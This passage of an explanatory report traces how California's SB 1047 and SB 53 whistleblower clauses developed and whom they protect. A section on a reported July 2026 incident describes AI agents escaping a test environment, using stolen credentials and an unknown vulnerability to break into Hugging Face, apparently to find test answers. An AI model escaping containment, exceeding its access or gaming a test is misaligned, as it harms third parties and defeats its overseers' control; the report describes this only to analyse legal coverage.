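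The San Francisco Public Press made a more serious charge, that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. It said the law protects reports of just four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require injury or death. But employees may also report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition lies in the future, or a breach of SB 53, which need not have hurt anyone. The list of incidents determines who is a covered employee and what companies must report to the state, not what employees may report.

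Wiener was therefore right when he told the newspaper that protection applied "before or after" harm. The claim that it applies only after harm is closer to the truth for an employee who reports that the company concealed a critical safety incident. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, the company usually has no duty to report an incident until someone has suffered harm, except when a model deceives its developer.

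### A release against internal safety rules

Suppose an OpenAI employee learns that a partner is offering a new model to the public before OpenAI's safety reviewers have approved it, much as happened in India. She tells the Attorney General and later, when nothing happens, a newspaper. Suppose also that the model is large enough for both bills to cover it. The analysis below is inferred from the bills' texts.

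Section 1102.5 alone protects her only if she can reasonably connect the release to a breach of law, because breaking a company rule is not illegal in itself.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol and follow it as written. If the protocol required the reviewers' approval, she could have reported a breach of the bill. Otherwise, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been hard to argue about an early version of GPT-4 in a search engine.

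SB 53 gives much the same result. A large developer must follow its published framework, which must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model. If the release violated the framework, section 1107.1 protects her if she is a covered employee, and section 1102.5 does if she is not. OpenAI might reply that the framework did not cover a partner's test, or that the test was an evaluation, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. Even if OpenAI were right, she would still be protected if she reasonably believed that the release violated the framework.

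The watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 raised a similar question. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework. An employee with reasonable grounds for the watchdog's suspicion could have gone to the Attorney General without waiting to see whether it was correct.

None of the three laws protects the employee's conversation with the newspaper. Her earlier report would still be protected. If OpenAI fired her after both, SB 53 would require it to prove that it would have fired her over the newspaper story even if she had never made the report. That might be easy if she had leaked confidential test results. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could have published her complaint, without the confidential parts, if this served the public interest. SB 53 has no such provision,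 but it lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other government bodies.

Former employees have less protection than current ones. Someone dismissed for a protected report can presumably sue, but neither clause mentions people who first speak up after leaving. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act does name former employees, according to Luskin. Neither clause would have protected Saunders and Kokotajlo's August 2024 letter, because they had already left OpenAI, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders, and gave the letter to the press. The clauses also would not have covered the Right to Warn letter, because its signatories addressed the public.

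### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

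Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions suggest why. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is reported to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. A model's deception can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception.

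SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted autonomously without a user's request or when technical controls failed critically. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

The thresholds are less restrictive for employees than for companies. A covered employee could have warned in June that the test environment was insecure, without waiting for an incident. To be protected, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the models might, for instance, carry out an unsupervised cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to argue before the hack, and even afterwards five exposed datasets would not have settled it. An employee outside the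 covered group would have needed to point to a breach of law.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state appeared to be singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

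If the state's figures are right, some OpenAI staff probably knew about dozens of incidents that the public did not, which fits Saunders and Kokotajlo's argument that employees find out first. SB 53 did not necessarily require OpenAI to report these incidents. But if OpenAI made materially misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk, rather than AI safety in general, any employee with reasonable cause to believe so could have reported it under section 1102.5.

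### Use and implementation in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody was publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower clause. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta opened his investigation in September after the Hugging Face hack. There is no public sign that an employee's report prompted it. Because such reports are confidential, the lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has used the clause.

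The first official figures should come from the Attorney General's yearly summary, which SB 53 requires from 1 January 2027. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and contains only anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. It need not include reports from other employees under section 1102.5 or reports that stayed inside a company. A low number could mean that there was little to report, that employees were afraid to report, or that they used another channel.

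Much also depends on whether officials can judge what employees tell them. Ganz and Koch reported that in a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Hirst and Hossain write in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

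Ganz and Koch also hope that the Office of Emergency Services will demand detailed risk assessments from companies, so that less depends on individual employees. SB 53 requires the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries but does not clearly let it dictate their contents. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it does not have to review who counts as a covered employee or how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

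## How far former employees influenced the two bills

SB 1047 already had a whistleblower clause when Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, two months before Kokotajlo resigned and almost four months before the Right to Warn letter. The former employees' public campaign therefore came too late to explain the clause's origin. An insider may have suggested it privately, as Wiener's office had been consulting people in the tech industry since the previous autumn. How much the former employees changed the clause after the bill was introduced is harder to determine.

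### The clause before the Right to Warn letter

The first version of the whistleblower clause, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was short. If employees had reasonable cause to believe that their developer had breached the bill's safety duties, the developer could not stop them from telling the Attorney General or punish them for doing so. The developer had to tell staff about these rights, and the Attorney General could publish a complaint if this served the public interest. The clause did not mention contractors or an internal reporting channel, and did not cover dangers that broke no law.

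The bill's drafters tied both bans to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and relied on the code's existing provisions for remedies. Section 1102.5 already protected employees who told a government agency about a breach of any state statute, so staff would have had much the same protection if Wiener had left the clause out. The bill's safety duties probably mattered more to whistleblowers at this stage, because they created new violations to report.

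In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill, said the clause would help violations come to light through "those closest to the actual development of these models". Saunders and Kokotajlo made much the same argument in August, when they wrote that a lab's employees would be the first to know. So they did not introduce the argument to the legislature, though it is an obvious one for any whistleblower law.

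### The June 2024 committee analysis

The strongest evidence of influence is *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 18 June 2024, two weeks after the Right to Warn letter. It opens with three paragraphs of the letter about the risks of AI, up to human extinction, and companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight. The staff then cited the signatories' complaint that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know, and wrote that SB 1047 "seeks to strengthen those obligations".

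The committee's staff first used the letter to argue for the bill as a whole. Whistleblowers come up again much later, in a list of six matters Wiener had agreed to keep working on, which included "expanding whistleblower protections" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The staff did not say who had asked for this or why. The committee rewrote much of the bill that day, but the whistleblower clause in its summary is the same as the one the Senate committee had described in April.

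At the hearing, Wiener said the protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning" and called the coming changes "some refinements", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). His two main witnesses, Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, came from groups that sponsored the bill. They had two minutes each, and neither mentioned whistleblowers in their opening statements.

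The link between the letter and the expanded clause rests mostly on their timing and on what the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a reporter that August. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, she said she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements. She must have meant the expansion, since the bill already contained the original clause. In a written statement she added that protection should extend beyond the known risks of advanced AI, because these systems might cause harms "that we cannot yet predict".

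Bauer-Kahan's account deserves some caution, because politicians like to be seen standing up for whistleblowers. But it is specific and fits the timing. She also sat on the Judiciary Committee, which was to work on the clause next, so she was well placed to act on her concern.

### What the legislature added that summer

By the time the bill passed, the clause was several times longer. The California Legislature had extended it to contractors, advisers and corporate officers, let workers report to the Labor Commissioner as well, and required developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It had also barred developers from using terms of employment to block reports, and protected reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law.

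The protection for reporting dangers that break no law most directly addresses the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories had objected that ordinary whistleblower law covers only illegal activity. The Markup also linked the protection to the letter. The ban on using employment terms to block reports fits Bauer-Kahan's concern about nondisclosure agreements.

Protecting employees who reported dangers that broke no law changed SB 1047 less than it might appear, because the bill already prohibited developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who reported such a release would have been reporting a violation anyway. The new wording mattered mainly for models still in training or testing and for models too small for the bill's other rules, which the clause expressly covered. It would have mattered far more in a law with fewer safety duties,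 such as SB 53, which California later enacted.

### Other explanations for the expansion

The sponsors are the most obvious alternative source of the new wording. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice had backed SB 1047 since at least April, and they may well have supplied some of the wording, since sponsors of a California bill often help to draft it. But in the letters of support that the two committees quoted, the sponsors stressed testing, security and fair pricing. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that whistleblowers were their priority before June, though this is weak evidence because committee staff chose the passages.

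Older laws explain much of the clause's form. The reasonable-cause standard came from Section 1102.5. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former tech worker who wrote a handbook for whistleblowers, co-sponsored the act. The final version of SB 1047's clause expressly preserves a section of the Government Code that the act had strengthened, so the drafters evidently had the act in mind. Google employees had also called for AI whistleblower protections in 2021, after the company dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team. None of this explains why legislators expanded the clause in the summer of 2024.

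Press coverage better explains the timing, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the former employees. Vox published its reports on OpenAI's exit agreements shortly before the committee met, and Kokotajlo had shared details with the reporter. The punitive agreements that Bauer-Kahan mentioned were news largely because people who had left OpenAI talked about them.

The former employees probably did not write the new provisions, and lawmakers might have expanded the whistleblower clause somewhat without them. But they supplied the example that made a routine clause look inadequate, and the legislator who says she helped expand it cited their complaint as her reason.

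### The August letter and the veto

The August letter, by contrast, came after the clause was drafted and cannot plausibly have changed it. The Markup published an article shortly before an Assembly committee voted on the bill on 15 August, and the article already described protection for contractors, for reports to the Labor Commissioner and for reports about dangers beyond violations of law. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a week later and praised provisions that were already in the bill. According to FastDemocracy, the legislature last amended the bill on 22 August, which is also the date on the earlier of the two copies of their letter.

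The letter may have influenced votes, but there is little sign of a large effect. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30–9 the next day, with more opposition than in May. Legislators also heard from many other people. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's* listed OpenAI's former employees among the bill's supporters, alongside Anthropic, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

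After these votes, the bill awaited only Newsom's decision. In September, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, asked him to sign it. They argued that powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could reasonably test for those risks. Support among insiders thus extended well beyond two former OpenAI employees. Saunders also testified to the US Senate that month, but federal legislators had no vote on the California bill.

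Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. The veto blocked the bill's whistleblower protections, as Broad-Cavanagh notes in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, but Newsom's veto message did not mention whistleblowers, and he gave no sign that he objected to the clause. The former employees had failed to persuade him to accept the rest of the bill.

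### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The whistleblower clause in SB 1047 had drawn little open opposition. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about the bill but said little about whistleblowers, according to The Markup, and Kwon's letter for OpenAI did not mention them. This made the clause a sensible starting point for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

By the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, both of which Wiener had carried over from SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes protection for workers who report "critical risks" and a requirement that developers let them report anonymously. In the California Legislature's (2025) early draft, an employee needed only a good-faith belief to use the internal reporting channel, as in SB 1047. The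 Senate passed the bill 37–0 before Wiener added the safety and transparency duties that make up most of the final law.

Those duties owe more to the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. In its June 2025 report, the group listed whistleblower protection among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent, and suggested that legislators consider covering more than violations of law. Wiener had announced SB 53's whistleblower clause in February, before the group published even a draft, so the clause can't have come from the report. But the report probably made the clause easier for Newsom to accept, since it came from experts he had chosen. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations on transparency.

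Amendments then narrowed the clause in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. They removed contractors and replaced "employee" with the much smaller category of "covered employee". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the 5 September version for a hearing six days later. That schedule left little time for anyone to contest the change.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who had backed SB 53 partly for the broad whistleblower provisions in its earlier drafts, complained that the final text was "winnowed down", according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Margaux Ewen, who directs a whistleblower protection programme, told the newspaper that the narrowing threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation.

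It is unclear who asked for the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended it by citing companies' worries about trade secrets, which suggests that industry's concerns carried some weight. But Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, which did protect contractors, so his defence looks more like acceptance of a compromise than a principle the group had always held.

Wiener told Pho in 2026 that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. He was responding to the Hugging Face hack, so his remark does not show what he thinks about leaving out contractors.

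Former OpenAI employees' role in SB 53, if any, is much harder to establish than their role in SB 1047. Their clearest contribution is indirect. SB 53 kept the central additions made to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024: protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and an anonymous channel with monthly updates. If the former employees helped bring about those additions, they deserve some credit for the same provisions in SB 53, even if they had nothing to do with its drafts.

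### The four requests and the final law

The Right to Warn signatories made their four requests to companies, so the law was unlikely to match them exactly. SB 53 addresses their complaint about existing law more closely than it follows the requests.

SB 53 only partly meets the first request, which concerned agreements that forbid criticism, because companies can still ask departing employees to stay silent in public. OpenAI's voluntary policy change in May 2024 went further than the law does, but a company can reverse such a change.

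The second request, for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns, came closest to being met, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous channel. But the signatories wanted the channel to reach regulators and a suitable independent organisation as well, and to be open to former employees. SB 53's channel is internal to the company, and the law does not create such an organisation.

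That omission matters because employees' warnings need checking. Kokotajlo told CalMatters in 2024 that people who raise concerns will sometimes be wrong and sometimes right, and he wanted organisations with enough expertise to tell the difference. He said that even SB 1047, though a step in the right direction, did not go far enough.

SB 53 does almost nothing about the third request, for a culture of open criticism. A culture is hard to legislate, but the law could have protected employees who raise concerns publicly without revealing trade secrets. Neither bill met the fourth request, for protection when employees publish confidential information as a last resort. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not press California for this protection in August 2024.
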